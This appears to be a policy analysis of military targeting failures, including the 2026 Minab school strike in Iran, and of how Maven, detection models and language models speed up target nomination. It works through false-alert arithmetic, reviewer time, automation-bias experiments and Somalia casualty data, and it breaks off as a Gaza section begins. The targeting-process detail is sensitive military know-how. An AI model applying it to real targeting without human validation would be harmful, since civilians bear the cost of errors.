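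The United States has published little about what went wrong in the Iran school strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late September. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility.

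The most detailed official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard is lower than the one for proof in a criminal trial, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information.

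Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, explains that in the mission's view, US forces chose the school building as a target and recklessly failed to verify what it was. This is different from finding that they knowingly attacked a school. The mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at a neighbouring military site had missed and hit the school.

Lawyers dispute the war-crime finding. A critique published by Opinio Juris calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, while *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission should have done more to support its case. One difficulty is that under Additional Protocol I, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian losses. Someone who sincerely believes a school is a barracks may not know that. The attack could still be unlawful if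 the attacker failed to take feasible precautions.

The available evidence strongly suggests that the target data was outdated, but it lacks detail. The mission wrote that "credible civil society organizations" considered outdated intelligence and other failures of verification the most likely explanation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that US military databases still identified the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, when it was operating as a school. Neither account gives the date when the database entry was made or last checked. It is also not publicly known whether the commander received the warning that the 2015 estimation method required for images more than 90 days old.

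Even less is known about the no-strike check. If the school was on the list, staff either failed to consult it, as in Kunduz, or decided that the listing no longer applied. If the school was missing from the list, staff could have followed the procedure correctly and still approved the attack, as in Belgrade. The United States could show which of these happened by publishing the relevant page of its investigation.

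Software probably played some part, but nobody has shown that it caused the mistake. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so it probably supported the Minab strike too. This does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target, and Pentagon officials insist that the system does not select targets independently.

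The Yeshiva World reports that after the attack, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Officials evidently thought the system could have done more to prevent such mistakes. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst who sees a warning has to get the record changed another way.

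In 2025, the Trump administration had also ended the Pentagon's main programme for reducing civilian harm. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. That is plausible, but they did not describe a specific check that would have saved the school.

### Advance approval, haste or bad data?

The table below gives a rough judgement of how much each problem contributed to the five strikes.

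| Strike | Advance approval or delegation | Haste | Bad data or bad interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Little: staffs reviewed this target individually | Little | Main cause |
| Kunduz | Little | Main cause | Some: the coordinates led to an empty field |
| Al-Jadida | Possibly some: an officer closer to the fighting could approve the attack | Some: nobody waited for a clearer picture | Main cause: nobody knew about the civilians |
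| Kabul | Little | Some: staff feared another bombing | Main cause |
| Minab | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the main cause |

None of the five incidents clearly happened because someone treated approval of a target class as permission to attack a particular target in it. At Belgrade, and apparently at Minab, staff attacked a building that they had wrongly assigned to a target class. A more restrictive list of target sets would not have helped, since almost any list would include military headquarters and supply offices.

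Five famous strikes are not a fair sample, however, because investigators look for a specific mistake, and approving a target set too broadly may never produce one. If commanders bomb a dozen power stations because "electric power" is an approved set, every coordinate may be correct and every file complete. The harm would appear later, in hospitals without electricity, and probably nobody would investigate it as a targeting error.

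Haste explains the Kunduz strike best. The crew might well have avoided the hospital if they had received a normal briefing and loaded the no-strike list. Haste explains the Kabul strike less well, because eight hours was long enough to consult other people and question the original theory, but most of that time went into watching the car.

The Belgrade embassy bombing is the strongest evidence that a long review is not necessarily a good one. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 90 per cent of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all consult the same wrong database, they can miss the error every time. Vetting, validation and the no-strike check therefore offer much less protection when they all depend on a single old record.

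The remedy is therefore to recheck a planned target against a different source shortly before the attack. For a school, that source could be as simple as a recent satellite image showing children in the yard or the school's website. Since Minab, Central Command has added more publicly available information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before it authorises a strike.

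## Where do algorithms enter the process, and how could they weaken it?

Staffs need time to recheck a planned target against a second source and to complete the other checks. Targeting software can free up some of that time because it searches images and reports much faster than analysts can. But it can also find far more objects for staffs to check, which uses up the time it saved.

In algorithmic nomination, software proposes a person or object as a potential target before any human has validated it. Somebody still has to decide whether the target is lawful and whether to attack it, and these decisions could get worse even if staffs complete every step of the procedure.

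### What the software does now

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes the system from the wider Maven programme, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Under that programme, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs computer models that recognise objects in satellite images and drone video. The Maven Smart System shows these detections on a map alongside radar data, intercepted signals and documents.

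In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a yellow box on the screen marks each object that a model has labelled as a potential target. A user selects one and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

Much of the benefit comes from gathering data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. Central Command's version of the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that it now uses significantly more.

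Speaking as NGA's director, Whitworth said Maven had 20,000 active users (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Palantir has also added large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, so staff can search documents and ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, said the models can also suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An unnamed NGA official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

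These functions originally relied on Anthropic's Claude model, and news reports described its use through Maven in the war with Iran. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use.

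NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from its communications agency, NCIA. The purchase took six months, unusually fast for NATO. The agency listed targeting as one of the system's purposes and said its tools include language models.

NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It has security clearance for NATO's classified network and can run models from the French company Mistral and the US company Meta. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that NATO deployed more than 50 applications within the system during 2025.

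Public accounts of NATO's version mostly describe its use in exercises. In one 2026 exercise, staff used it to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's responses, a very different task from choosing real targets. The system's director says NATO may also use it for missions.

### Which steps need a human decision?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes decision-support software such as Maven from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action. When decision-support software misclassifies a bus as a launcher, the error causes harm only if someone believes the classification and acts on it.

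The table shows where each function fits in the targeting process and what people still have to decide.

| Function | Place in the process | What software can do | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Target development; "find" and "fix" steps | Mark a possible launcher in an image | None to produce the alert, but positive identification must come before an attack |
| Fusion | Target development; "fix" and "track" steps | Combine images, signals and reports | None to combine them, but analysts must judge whether they describe the same object |
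| Nomination | Target development | Propose the launcher as a potential target | Whether to validate it |
| Ranking | Target development and the prioritised list | Suggest which targets matter most | Whether to approve the list |
| Weapon pairing | Capabilities analysis and force assignment; "target" step | Compare available aircraft and weapons | Whether to approve the attack and its method |
| Harm estimation | Capabilities analysis; "target" step | Map nearby homes and infrastructure | Whether the expected harm is excessive and what precautions are feasible |

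Detection and fusion can run continuously without anyone making a decision, but the other four functions feed into decisions that US and NATO doctrine assigns to commanders or their delegates. Whitworth described positive identification as the "prerogative" of the President, the Secretary of Defense and the engagement authorities they appoint.

Public evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report only that commentators think AI could improve collateral damage estimates. CSIS says Maven displays information about civilian populations but doesn't say it carries out the five-level estimate.

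Language models may be least reliable on tasks that require specialist knowledge. Blanchard and Bruun mention a chatbot that a US start-up advertised for choosing munitions, and cite a 2024 Intercept article whose headline called the chatbot's advice on airstrikes "worthless".

According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders emphasise that AI supports attacks and does not control them. The distinction is real, but software can influence a decision without making it. If Maven puts 50 launchers at the top of the screen and a doubtful warehouse at the bottom, the commander is free to choose any of them, but the software has already ranked them.

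### How much faster is targeting now?

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That is a large saving in staff, but the comparison was about efficiency, and the failed strikes on Iraqi leaders make the 2003 war a poor benchmark for accuracy. The smaller team could have worked as fast as the old cell and still made as many mistakes.

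In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Vision of Humanity cites a Central Command total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, an average of roughly 320 a day.

Using the US and Israeli figures, Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the opening days in Iran involved more targets per day than any other US or Israeli campaign in recent decades, and about twice as many as the opening days of Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2023.

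It is harder to say how much of this was due to Maven. CSIS credits Maven, in its guide to the system, with helping US forces strike ten times as many targets in a day as they could before. But CSIS also notes, in its study of the air campaign, that US forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list on the first day. Maven may therefore have helped match weapons to 1,000 targets without having found many of them.

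Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

The slower pace after day ten is slightly reassuring. CSIS thinks US forces added targets more slowly as the original list ran out because people needed time to identify and validate new ones. If staff had been approving everything the software found, they probably wouldn't have run short of targets. But aircraft also needed maintenance and crews needed rest, so the slowdown doesn't prove that validation was thorough.

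According to Whitworth, Army leaders are trying to use Maven to make targeting much faster, so that units can make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss.

### More nominations than reviewers can handle

Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations a day and ten reviewers split them evenly, each working a 12-hour shift. Each reviewer would have 100 nominations to check and, without breaks, 7.2 minutes for each one. The real workload could be lighter or heavier.

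A reviewer could compare a launcher's coordinates with the image and check for a nearby school in seven minutes, but finding out whether the army still uses a particular warehouse would be much harder. Outside agencies normally get ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets.

At the later Iran campaign's pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, the same ten reviewers would have 14 to 24 minutes per target. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

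Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval might not provide enough control as AI leaves people less time to intervene.

One reply is that an average doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. If they could reject 700 of the 1,000 nominations in a minute each, they would have almost 22 minutes for each of the remaining 300. This is sensible as long as reviewers use the one-minute review only to reject targets. A mistaken attack on a bus can't be undone, while a launcher rejected by mistake can be nominated again, although the enemy may use it later and that can also cost lives.

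Otherwise, the command needs more reviewers or fewer nominations. Giving all 1,000 nominations half an hour each would take 42 reviewers. The command could also set the software to stop adding routine nominations when reviewers fall behind. A commander who has replaced 2,000 people with 20 could draw reviewers from the other 1,980, unless they have all moved to different jobs.

Reviewers also need to know how the software fails. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour practical course for operators. That may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practise spotting convincing mistakes.

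### A good detector can still produce many false alerts

Launchers are rare compared with the lorries, cranes and sheds that look a bit like them. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are launchers, and it finds 90 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects.

The detector would produce 180 true alerts and 98 false ones. It would classify 98.8 per cent of the objects correctly, but more than a third of its alerts would be wrong.

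The result then depends on the reviewers. The table assumes that they pass every true alert and compares two rates of catching false ones.

| | Reviewers catch 80% of false alerts | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers validated | 180 | 180 |
| Other objects validated | About 20 | About 59 |
| Share of validated targets that are wrong | About 10% | About 25% |

These figures are also illustrative and don't describe Maven. They show that the number of wrong targets depends on the reviewers as well as the detector's accuracy. If hurried reviewers caught half as many false alerts, the number of wrong targets would triple with the same software. Experiments on how readily people defer to machines could help show which column is more realistic.

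The problem gets worse as launchers become rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 objects were launchers, the same detector would give 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Even if reviewers caught 80 per cent of the false alerts, more than half of the validated targets would be wrong. A detector that worked well early in a war could therefore become less reliable once most launchers had been destroyed.

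A wrong target might be a decoy or a broken launcher rather than something civilian, and staff should still check it again before an attack. But the 20 errors could also include a family's lorry, and a collateral damage estimate would normally leave out the people inside it.

Human analysts make mistakes too, so algorithms should be compared with people doing the same search. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA says it has helped commands by improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no error rates there. Whitworth said NGA had accredited two models by May 2025 under a new programme intended to make them more trustworthy. Outsiders would learn more from the models' false alert rates in different kinds of terrain.

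Designers can also make the detector more cautious. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 70 per cent of the 200 launchers but wrongly flags just 0.2 per cent of the other objects. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the false alerts, fewer than 3 per cent of validated targets would be wrong, but the detector would miss 60 launchers instead of 20. Commanders should make this choice openly, because it trades the danger from missed launchers against the danger to people in lorries mistaken for launchers.

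A local unit may also want a detector for something new. Whitworth described a system that lets troops in the field train a model in hours or days rather than months, as before. This could help if an enemy changes its equipment, but it leaves less time to find out what else the model mistakes for a target.

### Several checks, one database

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems, and can now do everything from finding a target to attacking it in one system. This saves time and leaves fewer chances for copying errors, but it may also leave fewer chances for a second person, looking at a different system, to notice that two records disagree.

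Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reviewers all missed an error in data they shared. If two reviewers check the 98 false alerts on the same screen and make the same mistakes, the second approval increases confidence without catching anything the first reviewer missed.

Language models could make shared errors harder to notice. If a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, a model that summarises the file will probably repeat the mistake, and a busy officer might take the summary as independent confirmation. Errors could also enter the detectors, because NGA wants its models to use more analysts' feedback. If analysts wrongly confirm that a crane is a launcher, a later version might learn to make the same mistake.

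Combining data can also expose contradictions. An old database entry might describe a building as a barracks while a new image shows a playground. Before Maven, the two might have been on different terminals in different rooms. After Minab, developers improved Maven's ability to flag such inconsistencies.

Whether this works depends on how the program is designed. It should show each fact's source and age, and count five reports based on one intercepted phone call as one source. NGA already labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" to warn readers that no human has worked on them (Freedberg 2025). The label is useful only if it stays attached when someone copies the detection into a target folder.

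Commands also need some reviewers who work outside the shared system. An analyst who has never seen the yellow box could look at the original image and describe what it shows. This takes more staff, so it makes most sense for targets where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Planned targets on the fast track

Software could lead staff to use dynamic targeting when they have time for deliberate targeting. Suppose it finds 200 possible targets an hour after planners finish tomorrow's list. A few may be launchers about to drive away, but others may be depots that will still be there next week. Staff could send the depots through deliberate targeting, but they may be tempted to attack immediately if an aircraft is already overhead and the software suggests a suitable weapon.

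This shift could weaken the checks even if nobody broke a rule. Outside agencies would have no time to vet the depots, the target folders could contain less information, and an aircrew might make a quick field estimate of collateral damage. These shortcuts exist for targets that would otherwise escape, whereas a depot found late has only missed the planners' deadline.

Software could also have the opposite effect. For decades, US air planners have used a 72-hour timeline for deliberate planning. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Washington research centre CSET, suggests that AI offers a chance to reconsider that timeline. If staff could plan properly in 12 hours, they could handle many more targets deliberately, including some that now go through dynamic targeting.

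The effect of algorithms depends mainly on which 60 hours they would remove. CSET found that much of the data planners need is stuck in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, so software could probably save a lot of clerical work. Its researchers think software could speed up planning while maintaining quality and human judgement, although they also expect new risks. A 12-hour cycle would be an improvement if it cut the copying but kept the legal review, whereas cutting both would extend the fast track's weaknesses to every target.

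Commands can discourage unnecessary haste by requiring staff to record, for each dynamic attack, when the software first detected the target and why the attack couldn't wait for the next plan. If depots kept appearing in these records, commanders would know that staff were using dynamic targeting for convenience.

### When an approved set becomes a search instruction

To search for an approved target set such as "missiles", a computer needs a more specific instruction, for instance to look for vehicles of a certain length and outline. Defense One (2025) notes that the Maven programme must be trained to look for specific things in large amounts of data. Blanchard and Bruun also note that decisions about general types of target can shift to an earlier stage, when a system is designed and developed.

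The approved set could then end up determining what goes on the target lists, which it was not designed to do. In the past, a shortage of analysts kept most members of a set off those lists. Analysts chose a particular fuel depot because it supplied two armoured divisions, and they had to explain why attacking it would help. A search for "military supply and storage" might return every likely depot in the country, and staff would then have to find reasons to leave depots out.

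The engineer's description can also differ from what the governments meant. Ministers might have had ballistic missiles in mind, while the software flags any long vehicle parked beside a military shed. Reviewers would then see targets selected by the software's definition, which no minister had approved.

This matters less for plainly military target classes than for mixed ones such as "electric power". Targets in the first ten days of the Iran campaign included missile sites, warships and air defences, according to DefenseScoop.

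People are the hardest case. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that can suggest someone as a target because his daily behaviour resembles that of other suspects. A taxi driver might visit the same houses as a group of fighters because he drives them there. If the approved class is "insurgent facilitators", resemblance to that class could replace evidence of what a particular person has done, which was also the problem with General Craddock's guidance in Afghanistan.

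A counterargument is that approval still only limits what forces may attack. Staff must still show that each nominated depot serves the commander's objectives, and each person must still be a lawful target. Long target lists also predate this kind of software, since NATO built one in Kosovo without it.

That reply is correct, but it works best if the search is narrower than the approved set. A commander could ask for loaded launchers within range of a port, or depots with recent military traffic. The legal adviser and the validation staff could review the instruction before anyone runs it. They would need to see the technical description as well as the name of the class, because they might otherwise approve a search for "missile launchers" without knowing that the model detects long vehicles.

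There is no public sign that NATO has turned a Council-approved set directly into a search in Maven, so this danger is more speculative than the volume of nominations or false alerts. It would also be easy to miss, because every nominated object could belong to the approved set and every form could be complete even if nobody had asked why the alliance needed to attack so many objects.

### Who gets the time that software saves?

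The legal reply to all these concerns is that the duty to validate a target does not depend on who or what nominated it. Regardless of staffing or system design, a commander needs the same reasonable certainty about a launcher whether an analyst or a computer noticed it first, and cannot use "the software chose it" as an excuse. But this duty does not give the commander's staff more time or better evidence to meet it.

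Software can help with some checks. At Kunduz, it could have matched the hospital's coordinates to the no-strike list almost instantly. It can also flag images more than 90 days old.

It would have helped less in Belgrade, because an automatic check against an outdated list just produces the wrong answer faster.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a warning. If officers can dismiss a no-strike alert with one click, and most alerts are trivial, they will soon dismiss them without reading them. For the most serious warnings, the program could block the attack until a second officer records a reason for continuing.

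NATO already uses a strict control of this type for some images. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke explains in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag can keep it out of the targeting workflow altogether. A similar tag could stop staff from aiming a weapon with coordinates that analysts have marked "for reference only".

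The most optimistic reply is that faster analysis gives people more time for judgement, but they could also use that time to process more targets. Whitworth said that NGA wants to let computers do their work "so the humans can be better at ours". If software reduces the work on one target from five hours to one, the staff could spend some of the four hours saved looking for civilians and asking a lawyer difficult questions, or they could process four more targets.

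Commanders make that choice, and much of the pressure favours more targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that cutting the time from detection to attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that routine use of AI could increase speed but reduce human consideration. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the first uses of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

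Faster identification can protect civilians. If staff identify a launcher in two minutes instead of twenty, they have eighteen more minutes to attack it on an empty road or watch for a bus. The benefit depends on whether the commander uses that time to protect civilians or sees it as a delay.

Commands could test whether their reviewers are keeping up by mixing old images of harmless lorries and cranes into the nominations and counting how many the reviewers reject. They would remove the test images before anyone could order an attack. If reviewers caught 80 per cent during a quiet week but only 40 per cent when nominations doubled, the commander would have good reason to add staff or slow the software down.

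## What does the evidence on machine nominations show?

No US or NATO command appears to have published results from such a test, so outsiders must rely on casualty counts from Somalia, experiments with volunteers, and soldiers' accounts of the war in Gaza. The experiments suggest that people reject machine advice more readily than many critics expect. The accounts from Gaza suggest a different danger, that commanders may tell reviewers to accept nominations based on little evidence.

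### Somalia before and after Maven

The Maven programme's object-recognition software reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis with Airwars and The Intercept that compared alleged US strikes in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. The first three rows below come from a news site's summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

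| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concluded that no evidence showed the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but did not claim that it had caused the rise.

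Most of the additional deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. Based on the shares in the table, about 9 of 64 strikes were harmful before, and at least 31 of 153 were harmful after. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

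A change in US policy could have produced the same pattern. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this lifted President Obama's "near certainty" rule there. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led US special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have led to more strikes, and more doubtful ones, without any new software.

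The looser rules already applied for the last nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. A more informative comparison would be between March to December 2017, when commanders had the looser rules but not Maven, and the months that followed, though nine months may contain too few strikes to show much. The two causes could also have reinforced each other, because software that spots more vehicles leads to more strikes only if the rules allow commanders to attack what it finds.

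Since then, the number of strikes seems to have depended more on who was president than on the software. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 US strikes in 2019 and 51 in all four years of Biden's presidency, although the Pentagon kept developing Maven under Biden.

The casualty figures are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or that Airwars considers fairly well supported. Shabibi's figures for four years alone add up to 104, so Shabibi's analysis probably includes weaker reports. Hiiraan Online has questioned how Airwars attributes some strikes to the United States, because the original reports mention only "international partners" and other forces also operate in Somalia. US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths.

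Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. It may have been only a few. According to Manson's book, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had trained them on Somali drone footage.

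Bot Mutiny notes that Shabibi's article includes no response from the Pentagon. In its quoted reply, Palantir called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians but gave no figures.

### Two strikes with a known link to Maven

Shabibi also reports, again from Manson's book, that Maven was used in the 2019 helicopter attack near Barisha that killed two farm labourers. US forces were raiding the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi about 300 metres away, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

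The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine whether the men inside were ISIS reinforcements or labourers going home from an olive press. If the survivor's account is right, the failure was in positive identification, so a more accurate vehicle detector would not have helped.

In the other case, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen, or whether analysts working alone would have made fewer.

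### Do people follow the machine?

Researchers call it "automation bias" when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion" when they rely on it less. Critics of targeting software usually worry about automation bias.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with time limits of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden.

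In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated probability was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder or they had done badly in practice. These changes measure the influence of the advice more than they measure error, because some of the advice was right and people did well to follow it.

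*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education performed on the same test. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of cases.

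Those percentages include cases where the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets would follow it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. The cadets would therefore catch roughly 92 per cent of the AI's errors, which is higher than both catch rates, 80 and 40 per cent, in the earlier calculation about false alerts.

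That figure can't be applied directly to a validation board. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a board normally starts with a nomination that another person or software has already labelled a launcher. The cadets also had a key showing which features to compare, and there is no such key for deciding whether an army still uses a warehouse. They worked alone, without a lawyer, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment does support having an analyst examine the original image before seeing the software's label, because that is roughly what the cadets did.

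Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although this did not guarantee that a particular answer was correct. A label such as "accredited model" on a targeting screen might have the same effect. Greater trust is reasonable if the testing was relevant, but could be dangerous if the developers tested the model in a desert and staff use it in a city.

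Another experiment more closely resembles the work of a validation board because participants had to decide whether to approve strikes. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when expected civilian harm was high, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

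The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The abstract describes this as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. That may be right, but an explanation can also make a wrong nomination more persuasive. To tell which happened, researchers would need to include nominations they knew to be wrong and compare how many of those participants approved with and without the explanation.

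Shereshevsky describes the study as a single one with clear limitations. The participants decided individually about hypothetical strikes, and they may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. A reviewer might behave differently when checking the eightieth nomination of a wartime shift while a commander waits for the list.

Trust surveys are even further from a real decision. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affected their trust in AI for strategic decisions. These officers are much more senior than cadets, but a survey records what they think about AI, not whether they would catch its mistakes.

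### Machines that plan attacks

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH, in which software competed with or assisted human battle managers. The results were impressive, but they concern how to carry out an attack, whereas a validation board decides whether something is a proper target.

In the first trial, software helped people find three times as many valid solutions to battlefield problems, which included refuelling friendly aircraft as well as striking targets. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense, a trade news outlet, that the machines made about as many errors as the humans.

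The second trial, in July 2025, tested matching aircraft and weapons to targets the organisers had already supplied. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a general told Breaking Defense (2025). That is about 400 times faster per plan, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as humans overall, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

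Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be faulty. A commander needs only one good plan, so the total hardly matters if the software can reliably rank that plan first. Otherwise, staff have to find the faulty plans themselves.

By the third trial, in September 2025, the best software was clearly ahead of people. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of its plans were judged viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the human plans, which typically took 19 minutes to produce. This compares the best of several AI tools with ordinary human performance. People who had practised the scenario might also have done better, since Air Force training doesn't typically cover it, according to Breaking Defense's *Air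 Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Even so, the gap is large, and there is little reason to doubt that software can now plan some attacks faster and better than people under pressure.

The trials resemble phases three and four of the US targeting cycle, where planners choose weapons and assign forces. They did not test whether the target was correct, so a good plan to bomb the wrong building would have scored well. The trials matter for validation mainly because they show which part of the work will speed up first. If planning a strike takes ten seconds and checking the target takes half an hour, the check becomes the obvious place to save more time.

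### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel is not a NATO member and has its own targeting rules. But its war in Gaza is the best-known case in which critics say a military combined blanket approval of a class of targets, preset limits on civilian deaths, and very quick reviews of targets nominated by machines.

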